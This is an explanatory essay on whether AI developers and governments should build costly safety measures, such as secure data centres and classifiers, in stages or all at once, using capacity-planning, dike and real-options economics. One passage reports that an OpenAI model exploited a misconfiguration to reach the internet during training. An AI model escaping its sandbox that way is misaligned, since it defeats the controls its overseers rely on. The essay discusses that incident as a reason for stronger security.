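# Building costly AI safety measures in stages or all at once

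## What it means to build a safety measure in stages

An AI safety measure is anything people build or pay for to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe or the harm from one. Examples include a data centre with guards and shielded walls, and a year of research into how models go wrong. Many measures are cheap enough that the order of the work hardly matters. Others take billions of dollars or years of effort, so a developer or government must choose whether to put a first part to use early and decide on the rest later, or to commit to the whole measure at the start.

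Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, faces this decision in protecting its models from theft and sabotage. A thief would mainly want the weights, the numbers that encode a model's abilities, because anyone with a copy can run the model. The company's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, describes two lines of work. Anthropic is hardening its existing systems piece by piece and aims to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements by July 2027. It is also testing isolated environments, with no connection to outside networks, as a defence against the best-resourced attackers. In May 2026 it postponed the isolation project in favour of the hardening, which it expected to improve safety more, and said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had a prototype and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments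 soon.

### The basic terms

A stage is a part or version of a measure that goes into use before the whole is complete and leaves a separate, later decision about what follows. A data centre is built in some order, but it has no stages in this sense if one contract commits the owner to all of it and nothing works until it is finished. A feasibility study is not a stage either, because it produces knowledge but does not yet protect anything. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of older entries from the roadmap, the isolation project began as a simulation "at very small scale", with an inventory of components and a first analysis of costs and timelines. The company would decide on next steps within two weeks of finishing. The first stage came afterwards, when the company began to put the controls from the inventory into its production systems.

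A complete system is a measure that someone commits to in one decision and builds at full strength and full coverage. RAND, a US research organisation, sorts the protection of AI models into five levels, and the highest, Security Level 5 (SL5), is meant to withstand the most capable states. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the US government build data centres at this level, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He would begin with small pilot sites that can run finished models but cannot train large new ones. These pilots count as stages because they would already host sensitive work for government clients. If the government skipped them and funded the full-size data centres in a single decision, it would be buying a complete system.

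Lead time is the time between deciding to build a measure and having it work. A developer can add a rule to a filter in days. Security features inside AI chips take years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft of a standard for the top security level, warns the companies that will need these features about the long lead time.

Hazard is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year and a measure would halve it. Each year without the measure then adds about half a percentage point to the chance of catastrophe, so a two-year lead time adds about one point. If the hazard rises as models improve, the same lead time adds more when it comes later.

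A stage's fixed cost is the part that doesn't depend on the stage's size. For example, designing an isolated network takes engineers about the same amount of work for one hall of machines as for ten. The discount rate is the yearly rate at which later costs count for less than present ones. At 5 percent, a bill of $105 million due in a year is equivalent to one of $100 million today, which is a reason to delay any spending that can safely wait.

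"Irreversible" can describe spending that nobody can recover or harm that nobody can undo. If a building's shielding turns out to be the wrong kind, for example, the owner gets little of the money back. A leak of model weights can cause the second kind of irreversibility. Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), and the company had no way to bring the copies back. Irreversible spending is a reason to wait for more information, while irreversible harm is a reason to act before that information arrives. Economists call the value of being able to wait "option value".

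### Three ways to stage

A builder can stage a measure by strength, deploying a weaker version first and improving it over time. Anthropic's hardening list works this way. The same systems stay in use, and each completed improvement makes them somewhat harder to break into. Until much of the list is done, a very capable attacker may still be able to break into any of them.

Staging by coverage means using the full safety measure in a few places first. Nevo's pilot sites would give a small number of machines the strongest available protection, while most models stayed in ordinary data centres. He suggests that the pilots could also house a model in an emergency, if it turns out after training to need more protection than its developer expected.

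The third way is to stage by readiness, which means building the slow parts now and switching the measure on later. This is the mission of the SL5 Task Force, the non-profit group behind the draft standard. Its aim, stated in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is for US companies to be able to activate the highest level within three to six months of choosing to do so. The parts may protect very little before activation, but they shorten the lead time.

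A single measure can be staged by readiness, by coverage and by strength. Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections are meant to prevent the theft of model weights and the use of models for catastrophic harm, above all with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started to put them in place while its most recent model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them, which was staging by readiness. In May 2025 the company staged them by coverage, applying them to a single new model, Claude Opus 4. The protections also include classifiers, programs that screen exchanges with the model for dangerous content, and by September 2026 Anthropic had had outsiders test three generations of its biological weapons classifiers by attacking them. This is staging by strength if each generation is stronger than the last,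 but Anthropic promises only that its safeguards will stay at least as robust as the first classifiers. It has also said it will expand coverage by extending protections of at least this strength to more kinds of use if its models come to give significant help to expert-backed teams seeking weapons of exceptional destructive power.

The isolated facility can also be built in stages, so the choice at Anthropic is less stark than it first appears. A company could build the shielded rooms now and leave its ordinary networks running. It could then move a few finished models inside before moving any research, and start with a small number of monitored outside connections that it removes later. Each step leaves the company free to stop or change course, but for a time the facility does less than its designers intended.

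### Staged release of a model is a different thing

AI developers already use "staged" to describe how they release models. In a staged release, a developer first publishes a weaker version of a model, or gives access to fewer people, and widens the release over time. This limits access to the model but doesn't build any protection.

The best-known case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It came in four sizes, measured by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. OpenAI published the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It held back the largest, with about 1.5 billion, until November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The company feared that people would use the larger models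 to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media.

OpenAI used the intervals to study the risk. Its staff watched online forums and examined the models for bias, while four outside institutions studied questions such as how readily people believe machine-written disinformation. On the forums, staff found discussion of misuse, mostly among people with little technical skill, which had declined by mid-May. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) says OpenAI "hoped to buy time" to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and for society to adapt.

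Each new release in such a schedule adds to the exposure, because more people hold a more capable model, whereas each stage of a safety measure should reduce it. The developer also does not fully control how much time it gains by staging the release. Solaiman and colleagues report that students at two universities had independently replicated GPT-2 before the largest version came out, and that one group had published a similar model. With the smaller versions and their description already public, OpenAI concluded that holding back the rest would not stop a motivated actor.

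A staged release can still give other people time to build a safety measure. Along with the May model, OpenAI published outputs from all four versions so that researchers could train programs to detect machine-written text. A working detector is a safety measure, and researchers had some months to build one before the largest model became public.

Economic models of release timing should be applied with the same care. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) analyses a firm that chooses between cheap "patches", which it can easily reverse, and costlier "pivots", which it cannot. The model uses the theory of irreversible investment, which also applies to safety measures. But it describes a firm timing changes to its product and managing its reputation, and does not include the protection that a partly built safety measure gives.

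### What the measures cost, and who decides

Money is the most visible cost, as in the tens of billions for Nevo's facilities. Safety measures can also use up computing power. A classifier that reads every exchange takes up chips that could do other work, and a security team that shuts down part of a data centre to contain a break-in leaves expensive machines idle. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a study from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a US policy group, identifies the value of this lost computing time as one factor that makes decisions about containment and recovery harder.

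Lost productivity may matter more to a developer than either. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told *Fortune* that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in places such as Iowa, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026), a Greek news report. Most of Anthropic's work on the isolation prototype went into measuring this loss by running real workloads inside it.

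Fourth, a safety measure can delay the developer's own work. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model exploited a wrong setting and reached the internet during training. InfoCom reports that the company then suspended training for the rest of the month while it developed and tested new security methods. In October it ended internet access during training for its most advanced models, a change that Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, links to a series of incidents. OpenAI spent money and engineering time on a large indexed store of copied web pages so that training could continue without the loss of productivity. This measure seems much narrower than the isolation Adler had in mind, since it cuts off the models in training and not the whole data centre.

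How much these costs matter depends on who decides. A developer decides on its own classifiers and security while competing with other developers. Nevo argues that a company bears only a fraction of the harm if its model is stolen or corrupted, and that it falls behind its rivals if it alone spends heavily on security. Adler had a similar doubt about a company isolating its data centres when its rivals do not. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates the plans the company expects to carry out whatever others do from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

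A government can spread the burden of a measure by building facilities itself, as Nevo proposes, or by requiring companies to adopt the measure or paying them to. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more", as quoted by Gupta in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. If a measure lets states check one another's compliance with an agreement, for instance through mechanisms inside AI chips, the parties to that agreement make the decision. A later stage then needs new consent from all of them unless the agreement already provides for it. Being able to decide later helps a single builder, but it can leave such a measure stuck at its first stage.

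### Two opposite errors

One risk is paying for a system that the threat has made useless by the time it is ready. This could happen with encryption. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that the US National Security Agency has warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies pose a "significant threat" to encryption, although a joint statement with other officials described the risk as neither immediate nor widespread. The draft SL5 standard lets secure sites exchange data over encrypted links. If AI systems learned to break the ciphers in such a network just after it was finished, the builder would have to replace some of its most carefully tested equipment.

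The opposite error is to have only part of the system in place when an attack comes. The *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put Anthropic and OpenAI at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, so their defences may stop criminals but perhaps not a state. Reuters could not verify the report. The SL5 Task Force thinks that, without a special effort, the highest level will probably not be in place before AI systems can automate AI research, which is when states would have most reason to steal them. Thiergart and colleagues judge that companies cannot add the slowest parts at short notice, so starting then would be too late.

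Building everything at once and building in stages can each waste money or leave a period without protection. A complete system with a four-year lead time protects nothing in the third year, when a staged one might already give some protection. A builder who works in stages can waste money if the second stage means tearing out the first. Staging by readiness carries some of both risks. If the threat changes before activation, the builder loses the money spent on the slow parts, and if an attack comes during the months that activation takes, those parts may not yet protect anything.

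## How large each stage should be when the threat is growing

Building in small stages means paying the fixed costs more often, while building in large stages means paying for protection before anyone needs it. Economists worked out how to balance these costs for factories around 1960, and Dutch researchers did the same for dikes. In the simplest version of the problem, the builder knows with certainty how fast the requirement grows and must always meet it.

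### A requirement that rises steadily

The economist Alan Manne studied how much spare capacity to build into a new pipeline, steel plant or motorway. *Capital Investment Planning* (Trippi, 1972) sets out Manne's simplest model, which also fits an AI developer that needs more secure computing capacity every year. The model assumes that this need grows by the same amount each year. A stage that covers x years of growth costs k × x^a, where k is the cost of a one-year stage and a is a number below 1 that describes the savings from building large. With a = 0.7, a stage of double the size costs only about 1.62 times as much. Building two half-size stages side by side would therefore cost 23 percent more than building one full-size stage, and this is the simplest case of the staging premium.

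After building a stage, the builder has x years before the next one and then faces exactly the same problem again. Let C be the cost, in today's money, of this stage and all later ones, and let r be the discount rate. Then

C = k x^a + e^(-rx) C

because everything after the first stage is the same bill, pushed x years into the future. Solving for C gives

C = k x^a / (1 - e^(-rx)).

A longer interval makes each stage dearer but puts off all the later bills. The total is lowest when

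a = rx / (e^(rx) - 1).

The best interval does not depend on the constant k, so it is the same for a measure that costs millions as for one that costs billions. With a = 0.7 and a discount rate of 10 percent a year, each stage should cover about 6.8 years of growth. The interval falls to about 2.1 years if building large saves less (a = 0.9) and rises to 12.6 years if it saves more (a = 0.5). If building large saves nothing, the best policy is to build "just in time", according to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare.

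A moderate error in the size of the stages adds little to the total cost. With a = 0.7 and r = 10 percent, stages half or double the best size raise the total cost by 5 to 8 percent. Cutting the stages down to yearly ones raises it by more than a third.

Manne's formula does not allow for safeguards that get cheaper with time, but it is easy to extend. The following figures are illustrative and not Manne's. Suppose the cost of a stage falls at a continuous rate of 40 percent a year, so a stage that costs $100 million today would cost $67 million a year from now. Discounting and the falling price then shrink later bills at a combined rate of 50 percent a year. The best interval between stages drops from 6.8 years to about 1.35 years. A builder who kept to stages of 6.8 years would pay 57 percent more than necessary.

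The need for secure computing may also grow by a constant percentage instead of a constant amount. Trippi cites a proof by Srinivasan that the stages should then still come at equal intervals, so each is larger than the last by the same proportion. Trippi thought such models were useful for planning a large, uniform industry but doubted their value to a single firm, whose costs and sales are less regular. Manne and a colleague applied them to the cement, metals and fertiliser industries in India.

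### When growth is random

In *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth* (1961), Manne models demand as a random walk that rises by a set amount a year on average but fluctuates by chance. Trippi reports that the formula still holds if r is replaced by a constant that depends on the amount of uncertainty. If growth averages one unit a year with variance v, the constant is (√(1 + 2rv) - 1) / v. This is always smaller than r, so each stage should be larger than under steady growth.

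Stages should be slightly larger when the threat's growth is uncertain. A stage may fill up early or late, and under discounting, paying for the next stage early adds more to the total cost than paying equally late saves. If the typical yearly swing in growth is as large as the average yearly growth, the best stage size rises from 6.8 years of average growth to about 7.1.

This result depends on each stage working soon after the builder pays for it. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* (Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello, 2000) adds construction time to a model of an electric utility that pays a penalty when it cannot meet demand. When a plant took one year to build, more uncertainty led the utility to wait longer and then build a larger plant. When a plant took eight years, uncertainty mattered much less, and for plausible values it led to slightly earlier and smaller plants. The paper also proves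 that the best decision depends only on the total capacity in use and under construction. A developer with two secure halls half built should therefore plan the third as if both were finished.

### Accepting some risk: the Dutch dikes

Manne's simplest model requires the builder to meet demand at all times. Safety measures can't meet an equivalent requirement, because some risk remains at any level of spending. The Dutch dike models assign a monetary value to this remaining risk and add it to the cost of building.

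In February 1953 the sea flooded the south-west of the Netherlands, killing 1,800 people and costing about a tenth of the country's yearly output (Kind 2014, *Economically efficient flood protection standards for the Netherlands*). Until then the Dutch had strengthened their dikes mainly from practical experience, with no specified level of safety (TU Delft, *Economic Optimization Example*). After the flood, the government's Delta Committee asked the mathematician David van Dantzig how high the dikes should be.

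Van Dantzig's 1956 answer, as restated in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2006), is that each dike heightening should return the yearly chance of flooding to its level just after the previous heightening. Since the water rises at a steady rate relative to the land, all heightenings after the first are the same size and come at the same interval. For Central Holland, the area around Amsterdam, Rotterdam and The Hague, the analysis led to a legal standard of one flood in 10,000 years.

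Eijgenraam, an economist at the Dutch government's economic policy bureau, calls this solution "both incomplete and wrong". It is incomplete because van Dantzig only asked how much to build. After the disaster the dikes needed work at once, so he had no reason to ask when. It is wrong because it mishandles economic growth. As people and property accumulate behind a dike, the same flood does more damage, so a constant chance of flooding means a growing expected loss. Van Dantzig put his whole allowance for future wealth into the first heightening, and his later heightenings only made up for the rising water. But anyone who applied his formula again at the second heightening would have to allow for growing wealth again. The corrected first heightening is smaller than his.

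In Eijgenraam's model the quantity to control is the expected yearly loss, which is the chance of a flood in that year times the damage it would do:

S(t) = S0 e^(bt - qh).

S0 is the expected loss at the start, t is the time in years, and h is the total height added, in centimetres. The rate b combines the rise in the chance of flooding with the growth in damage. Along the lower rivers, the rising chance of flooding added 4 to 5 percent a year, and b was 6 or 7 percent in total. The number q is the proportional reduction in loss from one more centimetre of dike. Each heightening has a fixed cost, for work such as drawing up the plan and bringing in the equipment, plus a cost per centimetre. The task is to find the heights and dates that minimise the discounted sum of building costs and expected losses.

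In the best plan, the builder waits until the expected loss rises to a ceiling, then raises the dike by a fixed amount u, which lowers the loss to a floor before it starts rising again. The interval between heightenings is qu/b, the time that growth takes to use up the protection the last one added. Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues proved in *Flood Prevention by Optimal Dike Heightening* that equal steps at equal intervals are the best plan for any dike not already overdue for work. If building costs increase with the height of the dike, as Dutch engineers find in practice, the steps stay equal but the ceiling and floor rise a little each time.

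The ceiling and the floor differ because each heightening has a fixed cost. Without it, the builder would add a little height all the time and hold the loss nearly constant. In an invented example, the discount rate is 5 percent, the growth rate b is 7 percent, and the fixed cost equals the variable cost of enough height to divide the risk by 2.7. Each heightening should then cut the risk about 12-fold and last 35 years. With a quarter of that fixed cost, it should cut the risk 5-fold and last 23 years. With the original fixed cost but b doubled to 14 percent, it should cut the risk 24-fold and again last about 23 years. *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas* (Eijgenraam, 2009) likewise calls for larger and more frequent heightenings when the expected loss rises faster.

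### When the first stage cannot wait

The ceiling follows from the rule that a dike heightening is due when the drop in expected loss in its first year equals a year's interest on its cost. Eijgenraam contrasts this with the usual test of a public project, which compares the sum of all future benefits with the cost. When the damage keeps growing, the lifetime benefits of a heightening can be enormous or even infinite, so it may pass the usual test long before it is due. Likewise, showing that an AI safety measure is worth its cost over its lifetime does not show that it should be built this year.

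If the expected loss is already at or above the ceiling, the first heightening must happen immediately. It is normally larger than the later ones because it also has to make up for overdue height. If larger heightenings cost more per centimetre, the first one leaves the expected loss somewhat above the usual floor, and the second comes a little early.

Backlogs are common, even though a smooth and predictable process should never produce one. Eijgenraam's explanation is that extreme events are, almost by definition, poorly understood, so estimates of them change in jumps. After the Rhine ran very high in 1993 and 1995, without a flood, experts revised their estimate of the chance of flooding. Dikes that had seemed adequate were suddenly below standard, and the government started a programme with a budget of 2.2 billion euros.

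*A mixed integer non-linear optimization approach to optimize dike heights* (Brekelmans, Eijgenraam and colleagues, 2014) gives results for twelve dike rings, closed loops of dikes and high ground that each protect one area. Five needed work immediately. Central Holland's first heightening could wait 36 years and would reduce the yearly chance of flooding from about 1 in 6,700 to 1 in 43,000. The second would follow 68 years later and the third 64 years after that, and each would cut the chance to about a seventh. Under the plan, the chance of flooding just before each heightening is lower than it was just before the previous one, because there is more to lose.

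Many dike rings consist of several segments, such as a river dike, a sea dike and a large sluice, and a ring is only as safe as its weakest segment. Brekelmans and colleagues found that the cheapest plan very often raises all the segments together, since leaving one low would cancel much of the benefit of raising the others. In one ring with six segments, however, two were so much safer than the rest that they could be left out of a round of work. For an AI developer, the segments might be its networks, buildings and staff.

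### What the models changed in the Netherlands

In 2008 a second Delta Committee advised the government to make the legal standards for all dike rings at least ten times stricter, because population and wealth had grown so much since the 1950s. The committee had not compared costs and benefits. Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues (2014), in *Economically efficient standards to protect the Netherlands against flooding*, estimated that following this advice would cost 11.5 billion euros. Using the dike models, they found stricter standards justified in only three regions: some areas along the Rhine and Meuse, part of the province of Flevoland that includes the fast-growing city of Almere, and some areas near Rotterdam. Those regions accounted for two-thirds of the benefits of the committee's plan, and limiting the work to them would save about 7.8 billion euros.

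The responsible minister's deputy accepted the results in 2012 as a basis for legislation, and the second committee's chairman agreed in a letter that November. The government then accepted a new Delta Programme containing the resulting standards, according to *Optimal strategies for flood prevention* (Eijgenraam, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2017). The saving is the research team's own estimate from comparing two plans on paper. But the main finding, that many standards along the rivers were too low while many on the coast were already relatively high, held up when Kind varied the uncertain inputs at random in a large number of calculations.

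The models also exposed a flaw in Dutch law, which set one number for each dike ring. Builders sometimes used that number both to test a dike and to decide how high to make a new one. A dike built exactly to the test level falls below it almost immediately because the water keeps rising. Eijgenraam therefore recommends a test standard to show when work is due and a stricter design standard for that work. The same problem could arise with an AI security standard if developers build only to the level that an audit checks.

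### How far this carries over to AI

The largest practical difficulty is estimating the growth rate. Dutch planners have records of extreme water levels, yet their estimates of the rise along the lower rivers ranged from 0.6 to more than 2 centimetres a year, depending on the place and the climate scenario. AI developers have only a few years of measurements. A safeguard that cuts the expected loss tenfold offsets 3.3 years of growth if the loss doubles every year, but only 1.7 years if it quadruples. Errors in the growth rate matter more for the date of the next stage than for the size of the present one. Making stages somewhat too large or too small adds little cost in Manne's model, whereas a builder who underestimates growth and keeps to the original date may exceed the ceiling for years.

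One of Eijgenraam's results can be applied with almost no knowledge of the growth rate. Under the best plan, the expected yearly loss, averaged over the time between upgrades, is close to the discount rate times the cost of an upgrade that divides the risk by about 2.7. Suppose such an upgrade to an AI developer's security costs $1 billion, including its share of the fixed costs, and the discount rate is 5 percent. The expected loss should then average around $50 million a year. If the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, that corresponds to a chance of 1 in 20,000 a year. The hard part is estimating the actual chance to compare with this figure.

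Security is also harder to measure than the protection a dike gives. Hydrologists can estimate how many centimetres of extra height cut the chance of overflow tenfold, though Eijgenraam notes that dikes also fail in other ways, such as by becoming waterlogged and collapsing, and that early results suggested these failures add far more to the risk of flooding than the legal standards assume. RAND doesn't give a factor by which each of its five security levels reduces the chance of theft. Without a value for q, nobody can calculate the ceiling and floor for a secure data centre.

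A developer can still get a rough guide to stage size by working out which costs recur with every stage. An improvement to an existing system, like the items on Anthropic's hardening list, probably has a low fixed cost per stage, so many small steps make sense. An isolated network has a high fixed cost, which favours a few large steps.

The third difference is that an AI catastrophe may be impossible to recover from. After a flood, the Dutch can pump out the water and repair the dike, and the dike models keep adding up costs and losses for centuries. Eijgenraam suggests that the government should insure everyone against the remaining damage, because there will always be a government and it cannot go bankrupt. No one could insure against a catastrophe that ended organised society. A theft of model weights is also irreversible, but the developer survives and can protect its next model better.

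Planners can adapt the model to graver losses by giving the damage extra weight to reflect aversion to risk, or by raising it to a power above 1 because a disaster that strikes everyone at once is worse than the sum of its parts. In Eijgenraam's solution, the size of the potential loss and the present chance of it affect only how soon the first stage is due and, if it is already overdue, how large it must be, not the interval between later stages. A developer that fears a much worse catastrophe than its rivals do, but faces the same costs and growth rate, should start earlier or with a bigger first stage and then upgrade at the same intervals as they do.

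This reasoning works as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is small. At 1 in 20,000, the world will almost certainly get through a whole interval between stages, so whether the loss is repairable hardly affects the calculation. It matters a great deal at 1 or 2 percent a year, because the plan depends on later stages that the world may not survive to build. In the invented example with 35-year intervals, half of the expected loss falls in the last quarter of each interval, so an irreparable catastrophe would be most likely while the next stage was planned but not yet built.

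## What is gained by learning before committing

Dutch dike planners would build in stages even if they knew the future, because the water rises slowly and paying later costs less. A builder who doesn't know how serious a threat will become has a further reason to build in stages, because they may learn after the first stage that the second is unnecessary and save its cost.

### Option value and quasi-option value

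*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) starts from the observation that, with most investments, firms cannot get their money back but can wait to learn more before spending it. An example from *Investment under Uncertainty*, a 1994 textbook by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, shows the value of waiting. A factory costs $1,600 and will make one widget a year forever. Widgets sell for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building today has an expected value of $600, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting a year and building only if the price has risen has an expected value of $773, even though the firm gives up the first year's sale. The $173 difference is the "real option value", the most the firm should pay for the chance to wait.

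Environmental economists had described a similar value twenty years earlier. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered a wilderness of uncertain future worth that nobody could restore after development. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who uses only today's average estimates will approve such projects too often, because the estimates leave out what people will learn later about the value of the land. Arrow and Fisher called the missing amount "quasi-option value". The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

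Economists distinguish real option value from quasi-option value. Real option value is the gain from keeping the decision open rather than committing now, so a positive value means that waiting is better. Quasi-option value is only the gain from new information, assuming the builder has already decided to delay. It can be positive even when the losses from delay exceed the value of the information. Someone who argues for postponing a safety measure because delay has "option value" therefore needs to say which one they mean.

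Neither value exists unless new information arrives. Arrow and Fisher assumed that it comes with time, whatever the planner does. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". AI developers learn about the threat partly this way, because they find out what new models can do whether or not they have built a secure facility. They learn much less about the safety measure without building some of it. Anthropic, for example, used its isolation prototype mainly to measure lost productivity.

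### An example with numbers

Suppose a complete system costs 100 if the builder pays for it now. The builder could instead spend 30 on a first stage now and 90 on a second stage later, but only if the threat proves serious, which has probability p. Both stages together cost 120, so the staging premium is 20. Let R be the expected loss while protection is partial, counting only harm that the complete system would have prevented. Staging is cheaper when

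30 + 90p + R < 100.

If R is zero, staging is cheaper as long as p is below 0.78. If R is 10, p must be below 0.67. The expected saving from staging is

90(1 - p) - 20 - R.

Being able to cancel the second stage saves the builder 90(1 - p) on average, before subtracting the premium of 20 and the loss R. If the threat is as likely as not to be serious, that saving is 45, which leaves 25 minus R. Discounting favors staging a little more. If the second payment is due in two years and the discount rate is 5 percent, it is equivalent to 82 today, and the value of p below which staging saves money rises from 0.78 to 0.86 when R is zero.

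The builder could also do nothing until the facts are known, then buy the complete system for 100 if it is needed. At even odds, this costs 50 on average, plus the expected loss W from having no protection in the meantime. Staging costs 75 plus R. If the builder will learn about the threat in any case, staging is therefore worthwhile only if the first stage prevents an expected loss of at least 25 during the wait. If building is the only way to learn, the first stage also serves as an experiment, and the builder would learn nothing by waiting two years.

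The example assumes that the builder learns for certain whether the threat is serious. Suppose instead that the threat has an even chance of being serious, and that the evidence reveals a serious threat 90 percent of the time but gives a false alarm 20 percent of the time when the threat is not serious. The builder then pays for the second stage 55 percent of the time, and the expected cost of staging is 79.5 plus R. In one case out of 20, however, the threat is serious and the builder stops at the first stage. If the resulting loss is more than 410, about four times the cost of the complete system, building everything at once is cheaper on average even when R is zero.

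A builder can also spend a little more on the first stage to make the second one cheaper. *Optimizing Flexible Complex Systems with Coupled and Co-Evolving Subsystems under Operational Uncertainties* (Ho and Isaji, 2025) gives the example of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Tower in Chicago. The tower's owners finished 33 storeys in 1997, with extra steel and lift shafts, and extended it to 57 storeys in 2010 when they needed more offices. If, in the numerical example, spending another 10 on the first stage cuts the cost of the second from 90 to 70, the extra spending is worthwhile when the threat is more likely than not to prove serious. It also raises the limit below which staging beats the complete system, again from 0.78 to 0.86. A secure data centre might get a similar benefit from floors strong enough to carry shielding not yet bought.

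Ho and Isaji focus on the difficulty of planning several connected systems in this way. A water network needs electricity and a power station needs water, so a planner who expands one may have to expand the other. If each has ten possible futures, the planner has to consider a hundred combinations. A secure data centre is likely to present the same difficulty, because more machines need more power, cooling and vetted staff.

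### What staging saved in satellite design

The best-known calculations of such savings for a large engineering project concern satellites. Iridium and Globalstar built networks of communications satellites to serve the number of customers they expected, and both failed commercially in the early 2000s when demand fell short. Chaize's 2003 MIT master's thesis, *Enhancing the economics of satellite constellations via staged deployment and orbital reconfiguration*, proposed starting with a smaller network and expanding it if customers came. Each expansion would involve launching new satellites and moving the existing ones to new orbits. Chaize estimated that this would save around 30 percent of the cost of building and running the network. That estimate did not subtract the cost of the equipment for changing orbit, which the satellites would have to carry from the start.

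*Design and analysis of flexible multi-layer staged deployment for satellite mega-constellations* (Anderson, Cardin and Grogan, 2022) studies a network whose operator can avoid moving old satellites by adding each new layer at a different altitude. The study simulated 10,000 possible paths of demand over ten years, starting from 50,000 subscribers, with 15 million expected at the end. A network launched all at once cost $1,088 million. Staging with a single layer cost $839 million on average, 22.9 percent less than launching all at once. Staging with several layers cost $622 million on average, which is 42.8 percent less than launching all at once and about 26 percent less than single-layer staging.

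The single-layer saving depends heavily on the cost of preparing satellites to move. If the extra fuel and tanks cost nothing, staging would save 46.5 percent. If they added half of a satellite's production cost for every planned move, staging would cost 4.9 percent more than launching everything at once. Anderson and colleagues had no direct estimate of this cost. They chose 22 percent of production cost per move because it best reproduced earlier results, including a 20 percent saving found by de Weck and his team, so the similar saving in the new study does not independently confirm those results. The comparison still suggests that a builder should look for stages that leave earlier work in place. For example, an AI developer who can add a second secure hall beside the first is better off than one who must rebuild the first.

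Some of the saving comes from paying later rather than from learning. Subscriber numbers grow 300-fold on the expected path, so half of the final demand arrives in the last 15 months. A staged builder therefore pays for most of the capacity late, which at a discount rate of 10 percent would save money even with perfect foresight. Learning adds to this saving because demand often falls short of expectations. With the study's yearly volatility of 30 percent, about two-thirds of the simulated paths end below 15 million subscribers, the number that the network launched all at once has room for in every case.

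A satellite internet operator can count its subscribers, but an AI developer may not know what an attacker can do until a break-in succeeds. In the simulation, the next stage is ready as soon as demand exceeds capacity, while a secure facility takes years to build. The study also leaves out the losses from running short of capacity. A real operator with too few satellites would lose some customers for a time, whereas a developer with inadequate security may lose its model weights for good. The satellite results are therefore evidence about how much money staging can save, the 90(1 - p) in the example, but they provide almost no evidence about R.

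### When uncertainty favours building at once

The satellite study found that more uncertainty made staging more attractive. Kort, Murto and Pawlina, in *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment*, proved the opposite for a common type of investment. In their model, a firm can build a project whole or in two parts. Its revenue depends on a market that grows on average but fluctuates at random. Building in two parts costs more in total, but the firm can choose when to build each part. The more the market fluctuates, the less extra cost the firm should accept for this freedom.

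The highest acceptable ratio of the staged cost to the single cost is

K = [g m₁^(β-1) + (1 - g) m₂^(β-1)]^(1/(β-1)).

Here g is the share of revenue that comes from the first part, and m₁ and m₂ are each part's share of revenue divided by its share of the staged cost. The exponent β depends on the discount rate and the market, and it falls towards 1 as the market's fluctuations grow. Suppose the two parts cost the same and the first brings in 70 percent of the revenue, so m₁ is 1.4 and m₂ is 0.6. With the model's discount rate of 5 percent and market growth of 1.5 percent a year, K is 1.23 in a market without fluctuations and 1.14 in one with 20 percent yearly volatility. Therefore, at a staging premium of 20 percent, as in the example above, the firm should build in two parts in the steady market and all at once in the volatile one.

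Kort and colleagues offer two explanations. When the market is very uncertain, the right to build later is worth almost as much as the finished project, however the firm plans to build it, so being able to time each part separately adds little. Uncertainty also makes firms reluctant to take any expensive step they may regret, and building in two parts requires two such steps instead of one.

The paper also explains why the satellite studies reached the opposite conclusion. If a firm must either build everything today or build part today and decide on the rest later, more uncertainty favours building in parts, because only then can the firm respond to news. In the satellite studies, the all-at-once network has to go up at the start. Kort and colleagues let the single investment wait as well, which shrinks the advantage of staging. For a safety measure, the right comparison depends on whether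 the builder can tolerate having no protection while waiting. If the measure is already overdue, the satellite comparison fits better.

Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten (2017), in *Stepwise Investment and Capacity Sizing under Uncertainty*, confirmed the result for projects of a fixed size but found that it disappears when the firm can also choose the size of each part. Building in steps is then always better than building once, and it results in a larger project overall. In one of their calculations for a single investment, raising the yearly volatility from 20 to 30 percent makes the firm wait for a price 80 percent higher and then build about 50 percent more.

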